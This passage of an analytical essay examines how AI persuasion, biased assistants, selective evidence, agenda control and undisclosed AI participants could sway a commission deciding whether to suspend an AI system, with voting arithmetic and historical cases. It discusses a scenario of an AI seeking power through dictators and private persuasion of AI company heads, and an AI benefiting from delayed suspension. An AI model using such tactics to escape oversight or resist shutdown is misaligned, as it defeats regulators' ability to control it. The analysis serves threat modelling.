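Cheap AI labour would let the developer offer far more in this trade. It could give every friendly office a tailored draft, a set of amendments and answers to likely objections. But this help would also be worth less, because a legislator whose own AI system can draft the bill in an afternoon doesn't need it. A patients' group that could never afford a law firm could also do its own drafting. If drafting and research become nearly free for everyone, the developer loses the advantage it gained by paying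 for them.

Some of what lobbyists supply would stay scarce, though. Only the developer can provide its internal data and the engineers who understand them. Finding out which legislators might trade their support, and for what, depends on private conversations. If every member could produce ten times as many bills, time on the legislature's agenda would become scarcer, which would favour whoever controls the agenda.

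Free work only loosely fits the definition of persuasion used here, because 150 hours of legal drafting is effectively a payment. It also can't win the suspension case by itself, because the developer has three allies among the nine commissioners and needs two more votes. But it could help those allies persuade their colleagues. The developer's AI system might write the questions that a friendly commissioner asks at the hearing and the draft opinion she circulates afterwards. A wavering member would then get the developer's case from someone she has worked with for years, and might not discount it as she would if it came from a lobbyist.

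### The assistant on the official's desk

An AI assistant that officials use every day differs from an advocate in how it reaches and influences them. A commissioner's staff can turn a lobbyist away, and if they let him in, the commissioner knows who pays him. She opens the assistant herself, and it can influence her without arguing for anything, through which of four thousand pages it shows her and how it describes the rest.

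Governments are adopting such tools quickly. Caputo reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact", and that the White House had ordered the agencies to adopt AI faster. The total covers all kinds of software, so it doesn't show how many officials read AI summaries before making decisions. But the agencies were also cutting their expert staff in the same period, which left fewer people who could notice that a summary had omitted something.

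Officials are under pressure to use AI for this kind of work because there is so much to read. In Caputo's example, an agency spent three years changing one number in a rule on fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments. At a minute each, reading them would take one person nearly six years of full-time work, so junior staff, a contractor or a machine has to select among them. Caputo is hopeful about using AI for this, and argues that it could let courts and legislators question huge records that they now have to take on trust. A commissioner could ask her AI assistant for every internal trial in which the system exceeded its authority, and might find the one that the brief omitted.

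The same ability makes a biased assistant hard to catch. Suppose the record contains equal numbers of good facts for and against the developer, and a summary has room for 20. A fair assistant would include about 10 from each side. A slightly biased one that fills 60 per cent of the places with facts favouring the developer would typically include 12 for and 8 against. If a fair assistant chose the side for each place by tossing a coin, it would still include 12 or more facts for the developer about a quarter of the time, so one summary isn't enough to show bias. Over 50 summaries the bias would be unmistakable, with about 600 of the 1,000 facts favouring the developer. But someone would have to collect the summaries and decide which side each fact favours, and people would disagree about many of the facts.

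No one knows whether such a bias would change votes. The closest human parallel is the caucus staff member in the southern legislature, an insider who brought legislators information as part of their institution's own service. That evidence suggests that insiders have at most a modest advantage over outsiders. Kalla's field experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot is evidence against a large effect, but a commissioner's assistant could shape her view through the information it selects, without making an argument she could resist.

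The bias can also reach officials who don't use AI. Even if the commissioner distrusts AI and never uses it, her legal adviser may use it to prepare the memo she reads on the morning of the vote. The memo carries the adviser's name, and she has good reason to trust him. But he may have checked every sentence in it without knowing what the AI left out.

An outside advocate has one advantage over the assistant because it can choose its side openly and argue as hard as it likes. An assistant that pushed too hard would lose the trust that makes it useful to a persuader. The commission also chooses its supplier. It can test an assistant on old cases where it knows the whole record, compare it with a competitor's product, or refuse to use one made by a company it oversees. Avoiding such suppliers is sensible, but may be hard if only a few companies make capable models and the commission oversees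 all of them. It would also do little against several assistants that shared a bias in favour of AI systems.

### Predicting individual officials

Tailoring messages to individuals added little in experiments with the public, but officials leave a larger record to tailor messages from. A persuader could use a commissioner's votes, speeches and written opinions to predict how she will vote or what would change her vote, which are different tasks.

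Predicting votes on familiar questions is fairly easy. Bergan and Cole used past votes to score each Michigan legislator from left to right, and the scores closely matched a conservative group's ratings, with a correlation of 0.95. Such scores would probably help the developer less with the commission, because a new regulator has few past decisions to learn from and a case about the safety of an AI system may not divide its members along the usual lines.

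Predicting who will respond to persuasion looks much harder. Bergan and Cole tested whether ten characteristics, including party, ideology, gender and the closeness of the last election, were related to how strongly legislators reacted to the phone calls. Only being a Republican seemed to matter, and with ten characteristics tested, even that could be chance. With 148 legislators, the study could have missed real differences, but a developer trying to predict how nine commissioners would respond from a handful of past cases would have far less data.

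An assistant could supply better data than the public record. Over two years, the former hospital manager might ask hers hundreds of questions about the case, discard some drafts and keep others, and mention doubts she hasn't shared with her colleagues. A model trained on those exchanges could learn which kinds of evidence she asks for and which arguments she drops after checking them. The training data would still cover only a few of her decisions, so the model might learn how she thinks without learning what would change her vote. The company that runs the assistant could also simply read the records to find out whether she was already wavering.

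## From persuading members to moving a collective decision

A persuader who wins over one commissioner may still lose the vote. Premise 4 is that swaying members changes the decision, but whether it does depends on how many members have to change their minds, whether they tend to do so together, and who controls the agenda and the evidence.

### How many votes have to change

Suspending the system takes five of the nine votes. If all nine commissioners favour suspension at the start, the developer has to turn at least five of them to block suspension. Suppose the developer has a 30 per cent chance of turning each member, independently of the others. The chance that a particular five give way while the other four hold is 0.3⁵ × 0.7⁴, or about 0.00058. There are 126 ways to choose five members from nine, so the chance of turning exactly five is 7.4 per cent. Adding the chances of turning six,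 seven, eight or nine brings the total to 9.9 per cent.

More generally, if s members favour suspension, the developer has to turn at least s − 4 of them. If p is its chance with each member, the binomial formula gives its chance of success:

P = Σ C(s, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(s − k), summed from k = s − 4 to k = s

Here k is the number of members who turn, and C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from s.

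Nobody knows the real value of p. In the policy experiments, AI won over 48 per cent of opponents, though most of its effect later faded. The lobbyists who briefed legislators had no detectable success. The table therefore covers a wide range of values for p.

| For and against suspension at the start | Members the developer must turn | 10% chance with each | 30% chance with each | 50% chance with each |
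|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 5 of 9 | 0.1% | 9.9% | 50% |
| 8–1 | 4 of 8 | 0.5% | 19% | 64% |
| 7–2 | 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 35% | 77% |
| 6–3 | 2 of 6 | 11% | 58% | 89% |
| 5–4 | 1 of 5 | 41% | 83% | 97% |

The initial split matters at least as much as the persuader's skill. A persuader with a 10 per cent chance of swaying each member is more likely to overturn a 5–4 majority on a commission than one with a 30 per cent chance is to overturn a 7–2 majority. Overturning a one-vote majority doesn't require superhuman persuasion. Against a unanimous commission, the weaker persuader has almost no chance, and even one with a 50 per cent chance of swaying each member succeeds only half the time.

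A member is pivotal if changing their vote would change the decision. In a 5–4 commission, all five members of the majority are pivotal. In the 6–3 commission nobody is, because suspension still passes if one member leaves the majority. The developer may therefore find the first of the two votes easier to get than the second. The former hospital manager could tell herself that her doubts won't affect the outcome, but once she has switched sides, each of the remaining five is pivotal and presumably knows it.

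Talking to everyone can also make up for not knowing whom to target. Suppose two of the six members who favour suspension are wavering, so the developer has a 60 per cent chance of persuading each of them and a 15 per cent chance of persuading each of the other four. A lobbyist with time for only two members succeeds 36 per cent of the time if he picks the waverers, and about 8 per cent of the time if he picks at random. An AI system that persuades just as well but talks to all six succeeds 61 per cent of the time, without knowing who is wavering.

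All these figures assume that only the developer is trying to persuade the members. If patients' groups have a 30 per cent chance of winning over each of the three members who oppose suspension, the developer's chance against the 6–3 commission falls from 58 to 33 per cent.

### One argument for all nine

The calculation also assumes that members give way independently of each other. In the extreme case of correlated persuasion, the developer has one argument, which has a 30 per cent chance of convincing everyone and otherwise convinces nobody. The unanimous commission then fails to suspend 30 per cent of the time, three times as often as before.

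But the 5–4 commission also gives way 30 per cent of the time, down from 83 per cent. Correlation helps a persuader that needs many votes. It hurts one that needs a single vote, because five separate attempts are more likely to produce at least one success than a single attempt is. With a 30 per cent chance per member, correlation hurts the developer at splits up to 7–2 and helps it at 8–1 and 9–0. Most real cases lie between full independence and full correlation. If the members of the unanimous commission moved as a block one time in four and independently otherwise, it would give way about 15 per cent of the time.

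Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, used the same arithmetic to argue for deciding by majority. His jury theorem says that if each member of a group is more likely right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than one member and becomes almost infallible as the group grows. Jury theorems assume that one of the two options is objectively correct (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2019, *Jury Theorems*). If suspension is correct, the developer's 9.9 per cent is the chance that a majority errs when each member has a 30 per cent chance of erring. On a commission of 21, where 11 members would have to err, that chance would be 2.6 per cent.

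Once the persuader has better than even odds with each member, the theorem works in reverse, and adding members makes the body easier to capture. With a 60 per cent chance per member, the developer would win over a single official 60 per cent of the time and a majority of a nine-member commission 73 per cent of the time.

The independence condition is harder to meet. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that it fails in many expert panels and perhaps in every courtroom, because the votes all depend on one shared body of evidence. They prove that as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the record before the commission would mislead a careful reader one time in five, its accuracy would level off at 80 per cent however many members it had. The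 developer's brief, with its sixty true claims and one missing trial, is evidence of this sort, because all nine people who read it lack the same fact.

Keeping members apart would not easily prevent this. Dietrich and Spiekermann see a fundamental tension between independence and competence. A commissioner becomes more competent by reading the best studies and consulting the best experts, but her colleagues read and consult the same ones, so her mistakes come to resemble theirs. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible but still think larger groups are more reliable. A bigger commission therefore offers some protection, but its shared evidence limits how much.

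Human advocates also send one brief to all nine members, so correlated persuasion doesn't require AI. But AI makes it possible for members to rely on the same source without noticing. If each member asks her own assistant for a second opinion, and all nine assistants run on the same model, the members may mistake the assistants' agreement for independent confirmation.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests how copies of one model can shift a group's consensus without coordinating. People and AI agents met in random pairs over 40 rounds and tried to settle on a shared description of an abstract shape. The agents' descriptions started out closer together than the people's and changed less. When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61 per cent of the words in the final descriptions, and people moved towards the agents'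 language more than the agents moved towards theirs. People initially resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but accepted it as it became common.

This influence did not always produce agreement. When agents made up a third of a group, consensus was 23 per cent weaker than in all-human groups. Groups settled firmly on the agents' terms only when agents made up three-quarters of the members. The task of describing a shape is also very different from voting on whether a system is dangerous, because participants had no evidence to weigh and nothing to lose. The result shows only that assistants built on one model are unlikely to behave like nine independent advisers.

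### Three commissions in a row

Legislators often respond to fears of capture by adding another body that must agree. Each such body is a veto point, meaning it can stop a decision by refusing. Suppose three nine-member commissions must agree, each is unanimous at the start, and the persuader has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each member.

To get permission to release a dangerous system, the developer has to persuade all three commissions. If everyone decides independently, its chance of doing so is 0.099 × 0.099 × 0.099, or about 0.1 per cent. If all three commissions have to agree to suspend a dangerous system that is already running, the developer has to persuade only one of them to prevent the suspension. Its chance of doing that is 1 − 0.901³, or about 27 per cent. Both figures would change if the decisions were correlated.

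| How members respond | All three approve a bad release | At least one blocks a needed suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Every member independently | 0.1% | 27% |
| Each commission moves as a block, independently of the others | 2.7% | 66% |
| All 27 members move as one block | 30% | 30% |

A single argument that works on everybody removes almost all the benefit of having three commissions. It makes a bad release about 300 times as likely, but barely changes the developer's chance of blocking a suspension.

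The political scientist George Tsebelis is known for arguing more generally that policy becomes harder to change as more actors have to agree. Whether extra veto points protect the public therefore depends on what happens when nobody acts. If an AI system needs a licence before use, inaction keeps it off the market, and each further approval required makes the persuader's task harder. If the system runs until somebody stops it, as with the nine-member commission, inaction is what the developer wants.

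Inaction is also easier to argue for. To get a licence, the developer has to convince members that its system is safe enough, but to prevent a suspension it may only have to convince them that the evidence is unclear and another study would help. Cautious people often say this in good faith. Even a short delay might be enough for an AI system acting on its own behalf.

Repeated votes work against the developer in the same way that extra vetoes work against the commission. Suppose the case returns every year, with six members again favouring suspension and the developer again having a 58 per cent chance of avoiding it. If each vote were independent, the developer would survive three votes only 19 per cent of the time. If members persuaded in the first year stayed persuaded, the figure would be closer to 58 per cent. Regular review is therefore much more valuable when members reconsider the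 evidence than when they reaffirm an old vote.

### Whom to persuade first

So far the persuader has treated all members alike. Economists have also studied what it can gain by choosing which members to approach and letting them influence the rest. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) calls this a persuasion cascade.

In Caillaud and Tirole's model, a sponsor wants a group to approve a project. Each member will either gain or lose from it but doesn't know which. She can find out by studying a detailed report, which takes time and effort, or vote on what she already believes. Suppose the possible gain and loss are both 1, and the effort of studying the report is equivalent to a loss of 0.2. A member who thinks she is at least 50 per cent likely to gain is willing to approve without reading it. Between 20 and 50 per cent, she will reject the project unless she gets to study the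 report. Below 20 per cent, she won't think the report worth reading. Above 80 per cent, she won't read it either, because she is already so confident that she will gain. They call such a supporter a "champion".

Suppose two members must both approve a proposal. Anna thinks she is 60 per cent likely to gain from it and Beth thinks she is 40 per cent likely to, and both know that anything good for Beth is also good for Anna. If the sponsor shows Beth the report, it wins 40 per cent of the time. If it shows the report only to Anna, it wins 60 per cent of the time. When Anna learns that she gains and approves, Beth's estimate of her own chance of gaining rises from 40 per cent to 40/60, or 67 per cent, so she approves without reading the report. If their interests were unrelated, Anna's approval would not change Beth's estimate, and the sponsor would have to convince Beth directly.

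A very enthusiastic ally does not help the sponsor in such a cascade. If Anna's initial estimate were 79 per cent, she would still read the report, and the project would pass 79 per cent of the time. At 85 per cent, she would approve the project without reading the report, so her support would give Beth no information, and the sponsor's chance of success would fall back to 40 per cent.

This qualifies the idea that the developer's three allies on the commission could win over their colleagues. If everyone knows they would support the developer whatever the evidence, their colleagues learn little about the evidence from their support. A member such as the former hospital manager, who leaned towards suspension but changed her mind after reading the record, would influence the others much more. A lobbying guide from the Democracy Center, a San Francisco organisation, similarly called fence-sitters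 "your key targets", according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2008).

Caillaud and Tirole also find that a sponsor does better when members' interests are more alike, because members can then infer more from each other's approval. A commission of nine safety engineers might understand the evidence better than a mixed group, but it would be more exposed to a cascade. Private talk among members would not necessarily help, because in the model the sponsor can do just as well when they talk, although Caillaud and Tirole call this result fragile.

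Their most unexpected result is that adding a member with a veto can make approval more likely. Suppose half of all potential members would read the report and would gain from the project 40 per cent of the time, while the other half would never read it. A single decision-maker drawn at random approves 20 per cent of the time. With two members, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one will read it. If the other follows the reader's judgement, the project passes 30 per cent of the time, even though both have a veto.

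*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) attributes this result to the effort of reading. In the paper's own model, where reading takes no effort and the persuader chooses how precise each member's evidence is, adding members always hurts the persuader. An AI assistant that reads the whole record brings the commission closer to that model, since Beth no longer has to rely on Anna. But if both rely on the same assistant, a cascade could start with the assistant.

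### What the members get to learn

A persuader who controls the evidence can win votes without hiding or faking a result. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters. Suppose a panel has one member each from health, banking and education, and an AI system will benefit one of these sectors, each equally likely, and harm the other two. A member gains 1.1 if her own sector benefits and loses 1 if it is harmed.

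With no further information, each member expects to lose 0.3 on average, so all three reject the system. If a test revealed which sector would benefit, the other two members would still reject the system. So the developer designs a test that names only one of the two sectors the system will harm. If the test names education, the members from health and banking each have an even chance of benefiting and expect to gain 0.05. They vote yes, and the system passes by two votes to one. The same happens whichever sector the test names, so the system always passes without anyone being deceived, even though every member expected to lose from it before the test.

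A unanimity rule would stop this. A member approves only if she thinks she has at least a 47.6 per cent chance of benefiting (1 divided by 2.1). The three members' chances add up to 100 per cent, so they can't all be 47.6 per cent or higher.

More generally, Alonso and Câmara show that under simple majority rule this kind of influence never makes a majority of voters better off, and sometimes makes a majority worse off. Requiring more votes can force the persuader to provide a more informative test, though it can also cause voters to reject good proposals. But if voters would all agree once they knew the facts, and they rank the possible situations from best to worst in the same order, they all prefer unanimity.

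In Bardhi and Guo's model, the persuader can show different evidence to different members. When approval has to be unanimous and each member's evidence concerns only her own part of the project, the persuader may do best to give the most demanding members complete information. These members, whom Bardhi and Guo call "information guards", will reject a project that is bad for them, so their approval reassures the rest. The most lenient members approve without evidence of their own, and those in between get partial information.

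Without a unanimity rule, the persuader no longer needs the strictest members' votes. If it can also coordinate what everyone sees, it can get approval every time. Suppose the developer privately advises each of the nine commissioners to let the system run. A commissioner knows that her vote matters only if the other eight split evenly. The developer can arrange its advice so that an even split occurs only when the system is safe. Following the advice is then the right choice whenever her vote matters, and otherwise makes no difference. All nine can reason this way, so the system keeps running whether or not it is safe.

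This is a warning about private, tailored briefings to a body that decides by majority, but several of its assumptions are doubtful. The members care only about the outcome, whereas a real commissioner also has to defend her vote, and after a disaster she couldn't excuse it by saying it hadn't been decisive. In both models, members know how the persuader designed the evidence and draw the right conclusions from it, but they can't order their own tests. The persuader also has to know what each member stands to gain or lose, and research on legislators suggests such differences are hard to predict.

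In these models, an AI persuader's advantage would come from working out which tests to run and who should see the results, and its eloquence would matter very little. A developer that evaluates its own systems already makes some of these choices. The commission could take those choices from the developer by specifying the tests itself and giving every member the same full results.

### The chair and the clerk

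A chair and the staff who prepare the meetings usually have agenda control, the power to decide which questions the commission votes on, when, and in what order. If the chair alone can keep a case off the calendar, she is a one-person veto point. A persuader with a 30 per cent chance of turning any one member would then block the case 30 per cent of the time through her, compared with 9.9 per cent through a vote of the unanimous commission.

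The order of votes can also matter when there are more than two options. Suppose the commission can suspend the system, restrict it to low-risk uses, or let it run, and three groups of three members rank these options differently.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | Suspend | Restrict | Let run |
| Three members | Restrict | Let run | Suspend |
| Three members | Let run | Suspend | Restrict |

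In votes between two options at a time, the members prefer suspending the system to restricting it, restricting it to letting it run, and letting it run to suspending it, each by six votes to three. The option put to a vote last therefore wins. If the chair first puts suspension against restriction, suspension wins, then loses to letting the system run. If she first puts restriction against letting it run, restriction wins, then loses to suspension. The developer could get its preferred outcome by persuading the chair that one voting order is more convenient, without changing anyone's opinion of the system. Members who anticipated this could vote tactically or demand a different order, but they would have to know each other's rankings.

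AI systems are starting to do some of this procedural work. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two Google DeepMind experiments that tested AI facilitators with 879 people. Groups of three spent five minutes discussing how to divide a budget among three charities, and their decisions helped determine where $7,200 in real donations went. The larger experiment compared a facilitator that mainly summarised the discussion, one meant to correct common failures such as premature agreement, and no facilitator.

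The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive, although measured participation did not improve. They also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitator had influenced the outcome. If commissioners reacted the same way, their satisfaction with an AI clerk would not be evidence that it was neutral.

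The analysis of shifts was exploratory and covered nine charities, so some may be due to chance. Shifting a budget by a few points is also a much smaller change than reversing a vote. On the other hand, these facilitators had only five minutes and a general instruction to help. Nobody seems to have published a test of a facilitator that was trying to steer a group towards a particular decision.

### Discussion among the members

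Members who talk to each other can catch an argument that would have fooled them separately. Suppose the developer's brief contains a flaw that each of the nine commissioners has a 20 per cent chance of noticing, and anyone who misses it votes as the developer wants. If they vote without talking, five have to notice the flaw to defeat the developer, who wins 98 per cent of the time. If they talk first, and anyone who has noticed the flaw can convince all the others, the developer wins only when all nine miss it, which happens 13 per cent of the time.

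This benefit depends on members looking at the evidence separately. If all nine read the same AI summary, and it leaves out the page that shows the flaw, discussion won't help. The benefit also depends on a lone objector speaking up and being believed, which is often too much to expect.

Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group can find the right answer only by combining facts that different members hold. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave such a task to 138 groups of three. Each person saw some facts about three job candidates that the whole group had and some that nobody else had. Each person's own facts pointed to a different candidate. Without help, only 32.6 per cent of the groups unanimously chose the best candidate.

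AI facilitation raised this to 56.5 per cent. The AI model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It didn't know which candidate was best. It was equally successful whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. But people revealed significantly more of their private facts about the best candidate only when it wrote to the whole group, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without help.

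Part of the gain may have come from more agreement rather than better judgement. Groups counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. Córdova and colleagues also counted about 60 per cent more messages expressing agreement in those groups, after allowing for how much each group talked. A facilitator that helps people agree could also help them agree on a wrong choice. Parisi and colleagues found no increase in agreement, perhaps because their groups were dividing money among charities, which has no correct answer.

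An AI system can also widen a discussion by adding arguments nobody has raised. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested this in two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which small groups discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes while a bot contributed missing arguments. The bot broadened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI. But whoever controlled such a bot would control which missing arguments it added.

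Discussion can spread a bad argument as well. Groups of like-minded people often end a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they started with (group polarisation). One explanation is that when most members lean one way, most of the arguments they hear from each other support that side. Polarisation would initially work against the developer in the commission's case, since six of the nine members lean towards suspension. But if the developer had already won over two of those six in private, polarisation would help keep them on its side. A persuader would therefore gain most by reaching members before they meet.

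An AI system could also join the discussion posing as a human. The commissioners know each other, so it couldn't pose as one of them, but it could take part in an online consultation or a technical working group. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed undisclosed AI agents in small groups working on shared tasks by text. The 786 participants identified AI teammates as AI 32 per cent of the time and mistook humans for AI 28 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. On average, agents that supported the others' views earned slightly higher trust ratings than human teammates, while agents that disagreed earned lower ones. Software could accurately tell the agents from people by analysing how they wrote and when they replied, so an organiser who ran such checks might catch them.

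An AI that identifies itself as one may be at a disadvantage when members bargain. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) describes a game in which 2,234 people, in groups of three, divided points by majority agreement. All the players were human, but some were shown to the others as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI received lower opening offers, joined fewer final agreements and earned about 18 per cent less per round. Dividing points differs from judging evidence, and the bot that added missing arguments worked even when identified as AI. Still, a developer trying to assemble a majority would have a reason to present its case through a person.

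## How institutions have fared against demagogues and swindlers

The 10, 30 and 50 per cent chances of swaying a member were guesses. But people have been trying to talk their way past institutions for at least 2,400 years, and some of these attempts are well documented.

### Working through a human leader

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts its writer's debate with a friend who thinks there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In the friend's view, anyone who finds a new way to gain power soon meets resistance because people notice something odd and adapt, so a society can't be hacked from one minute to the next as a computer can. The writer replied that if Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte could gain so much power, an AI system could choose similar people and help them do the same.

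Perhaps these men were mostly lucky. Lenin spent years failing until a world war gave him his chance. The writer replies that an AI could wait too, that a skilled agitator can destabilise a stable society, and that AI may itself cause upheavals such as mass unemployment. The writer concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, and says the AI would therefore back many of them. But backing many works only if they don't all depend on the same event. If none of them can win without a crisis, and there is a 20 per cent chance of one in the next ten years, backing a thousand of them gives at most a 20 per cent chance of success in that time.

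The three careers are also weaker evidence about persuasion than they look. Each man won followers and soldiers with words, but used force when an assembly stood in his way. When Bonaparte addressed the lower house of the French legislature in November 1799, the deputies shouted him down and called for him to be outlawed. His brother Lucien, who presided over the house, then told the soldiers outside that deputies with daggers were terrorising their colleagues, and the soldiers cleared the hall. Lenin's party won only about a quarter of the vote for Russia's Constituent Assembly in 1917, and his government shut the assembly down after a single sitting. Hitler had armed followers in the building when the German parliament gave up its powers.

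Some who backed a leader for their own ends later became his targets. In 1917 the German government let Lenin cross Germany on his way home from exile, hoping he would take Russia out of the war. He did, but his government also encouraged revolution in Germany. In January 1933 a group of conservatives around Franz von Papen helped make Hitler chancellor, expecting to control him. Seventeen months later, Hitler's men killed two of Papen's close associates and put Papen under house arrest.

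An AI that helped someone into office would face the same danger, since its ally would command the police and the army and might no longer need it. The writer suggests that AI surveillance would help future dictators control their subordinates. That could also protect the AI if the dictator couldn't run the surveillance without it.

### Two decisions in Athens

In 427 BC Athens put down a revolt in Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos. The Athenian assembly, in which any adult male citizen could vote, decided to kill all the men of Mytilene and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. Cleon had proposed the killing. Thucydides, in his *History*, describes him as "the most violent man at Athens" and by far the most influential with the common people.

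By the next day many citizens regretted the vote. Mytilene's envoys and their Athenian supporters asked the authorities to reopen the question, and they agreed because they could see that most citizens wanted this. Cleon defended the decision. Diodotus, who Thucydides says had also opposed the killing at the first meeting, told the assembly to set pity aside and argued that mercy better served Athens's interests. Thucydides reports that he won on an almost equal show of hands. A second ship set off about a day and a night behind the first and arrived just in time. Athens still executed the men its general had identified as ringleaders.

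Cleon had no troops or money to force the vote, only his influence and the citizens' anger. A second debate overturned the decision within about a day. Stopping the original order in time took people with a reason to ask for that debate, authorities willing to hold it, and a fast crew. If the ship carrying the original order had been faster, the reversal would have come too late. A commission that lets a dangerous AI system copy itself beyond reach could face the same problem, even if it reversed its decision the next morning.

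In 415 BC, a second debate failed to save the Athenian assembly from a bad decision. It had voted to send 60 ships to Sicily, where the city of Egesta had asked for help and promised to pay. A few days later Nicias, one of the generals it had chosen, argued against going, while Alcibiades, an ambitious younger general, argued for it. Nicias then described the enormous force he thought the expedition would need, hoping to put the citizens off, but they voted to send it. Some who disagreed kept their hands down for fear of seeming unpatriotic.

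Athens had sent inspectors to check that Egesta could pay. Their hosts entertained them in one house after another with the same gold and silver cups, many of them borrowed, to make the whole city look rich. The fleet had already reached the area when the Athenians learned that most of the promised money didn't exist. Just over two years after the fleet sailed, Syracuse and its allies destroyed what was left of the expedition and its reinforcements.

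Thinking again was enough in the Mytilene debate, where the citizens already had the facts they needed, but it didn't help in the Sicilian debate, where they were relying on inspectors whom Egesta had fooled.

### Long, Hitler, Roosevelt and McCarthy

Huey Long became governor of Louisiana in 1928. Ten months later, legislators tried to impeach him, a process in which the House brings charges and the Senate tries them. Smith's *The Origins and Significance of Impeachment* describes how the attempt nearly ended on 25 March 1929, when the speaker of the House passed over a motion to investigate Long and called a vote on a motion to adjourn from one of Long's supporters. The speaker announced that the motion had passed and left the chamber. Members protested that the voting machine had recorded their votes wrongly. One of them took the speaker's chair and held another vote, and members voted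 71 to 9 against adjourning. The speaker later blamed a fault in the machine, which he said had kept the result of the previous vote.

The House impeached Long by 58 votes to 40 on the first charge, that he had tried to silence a newspaper publisher by threatening to reveal that the publisher's brother was in an asylum. Seven more charges followed, including bribing or trying to bribe legislators. Long sent out circulars blaming Standard Oil, which opposed his plan to tax refineries, and called a mass meeting of his supporters. A New Orleans businessman gave $40,000 for his defence, and Long's brother Earl lobbied people one at a time.

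Convicting Long required the votes of 26 of the 39 senators, so 14 could block it. According to TIME's *Long . . . By Grace* (1929), 15 agreed to acquit him whatever the evidence, and six of those had sat on platforms with him while he spoke in his own defence. The 15 argued that the House had brought most of the charges after its special session should have ended. The Senate had rejected this argument the day before, by 20 votes to 19. The other 24 senators condemned the pledge but were too few to convict, so the Senate adjourned without hearing the evidence.

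Long later rewarded the 15, so we cannot know how many of them he and Earl had convinced and how many expected favours. The two-thirds rule also made their task much easier. If six of the commission's nine members favoured suspending the AI system, the developer would have to turn two of them under the five-vote rule, but only one if suspension needed six votes. With a 30 per cent chance of turning each member, it would succeed 58 per cent of the time under the five-vote rule and 88 per cent under the six-vote rule.

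After his escape, Long used state jobs to punish his opponents. In 1930 he won the Democratic primary for the US Senate, and a week later Louisiana's legislature met and cancelled the outstanding charges. ABA Journal's *Huey P Long Is Shot* reports that he went about with armed bodyguards known as "the skull crushers". No institution removed him, and he served in the US Senate from 1932 until his assassination less than four years later (United States Senate, *Huey Long Filibusters*).

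Hitler also needed a two-thirds majority, to pass the Enabling Act of 23 March 1933, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that broke the constitution. By the day of the vote, the police had arrested the 81 Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. Twenty-six Social Democrats were also missing, many of them in prison or on the run. Stormtroopers, the Nazi party's private army, stood around and inside the building. Hitler still bargained with the Catholic Centre Party, promising to respect the churches' rights. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against.

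The Act would still have passed with 69 per cent of the votes if all 107 missing deputies had attended and voted no, or if they had stayed missing and the Centre's 72 deputies had voted no. So, assuming nobody else changed their vote, Hitler needed either the arrests or the Centre's votes, but not both. Persuasion alone doesn't explain the Centre's votes, because its deputies had good reason to fear what would happen if they refused. No German court or parliament ever undid the Act, which lasted 12 years, until the Allies defeated Germany.

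Franklin Roosevelt seemed well placed to get his way in 1937. He had just won 46 of the 48 states, his party held more than three-quarters of the Senate, and he was a famously effective radio speaker. The Supreme Court had struck down several of his most important laws. In February he proposed adding a justice for each sitting justice over 70 who wouldn't retire, up to six, and suggested that the old justices couldn't keep up with their work.

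Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote a letter showing that the Court was up to date with its work, and Burton Wheeler, a senator from Roosevelt's own party, read it to the committee considering the plan. In July the Senate killed the plan by voting 70 to 20 to send it back to committee. The check had held, after about five and a half months. However, the Court had begun to uphold Roosevelt's laws that spring, and a justice who had opposed them had announced his retirement, so senators may have felt that the plan was no longer necessary, as well as wrong.

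Joseph McCarthy, a senator from Wisconsin, became famous in February 1950 for claiming to have a list of communists in the State Department. Five months later, a Senate subcommittee under Millard Tydings called his charges a fraud and a hoax, but this made little difference. McCarthy campaigned against Tydings, who lost his seat that November, and other senators saw that they might lose theirs if they opposed McCarthy. From 1953 McCarthy also chaired a subcommittee that could force witnesses to appear. Many of his colleagues doubted him but said nothing in public.

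McCarthy lost his influence after he turned on the US Army. Millions of people watched the televised hearings of April to June 1954, in which he bullied witnesses and interrupted constantly. In December the Senate condemned him by 67 votes to 22, for his treatment of fellow senators and not for his false accusations. The Senate took nearly five years to condemn him, although it had the evidence against him within five months.

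### Madoff's examiners

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power would start with the heads of AI companies, who expect AI to turn out well and are proud of what they have built. The AI would then reach nearly a billion people through those companies' products. The persuasion would happen in private, much as swindlers have privately tried to win over the people meant to check them.

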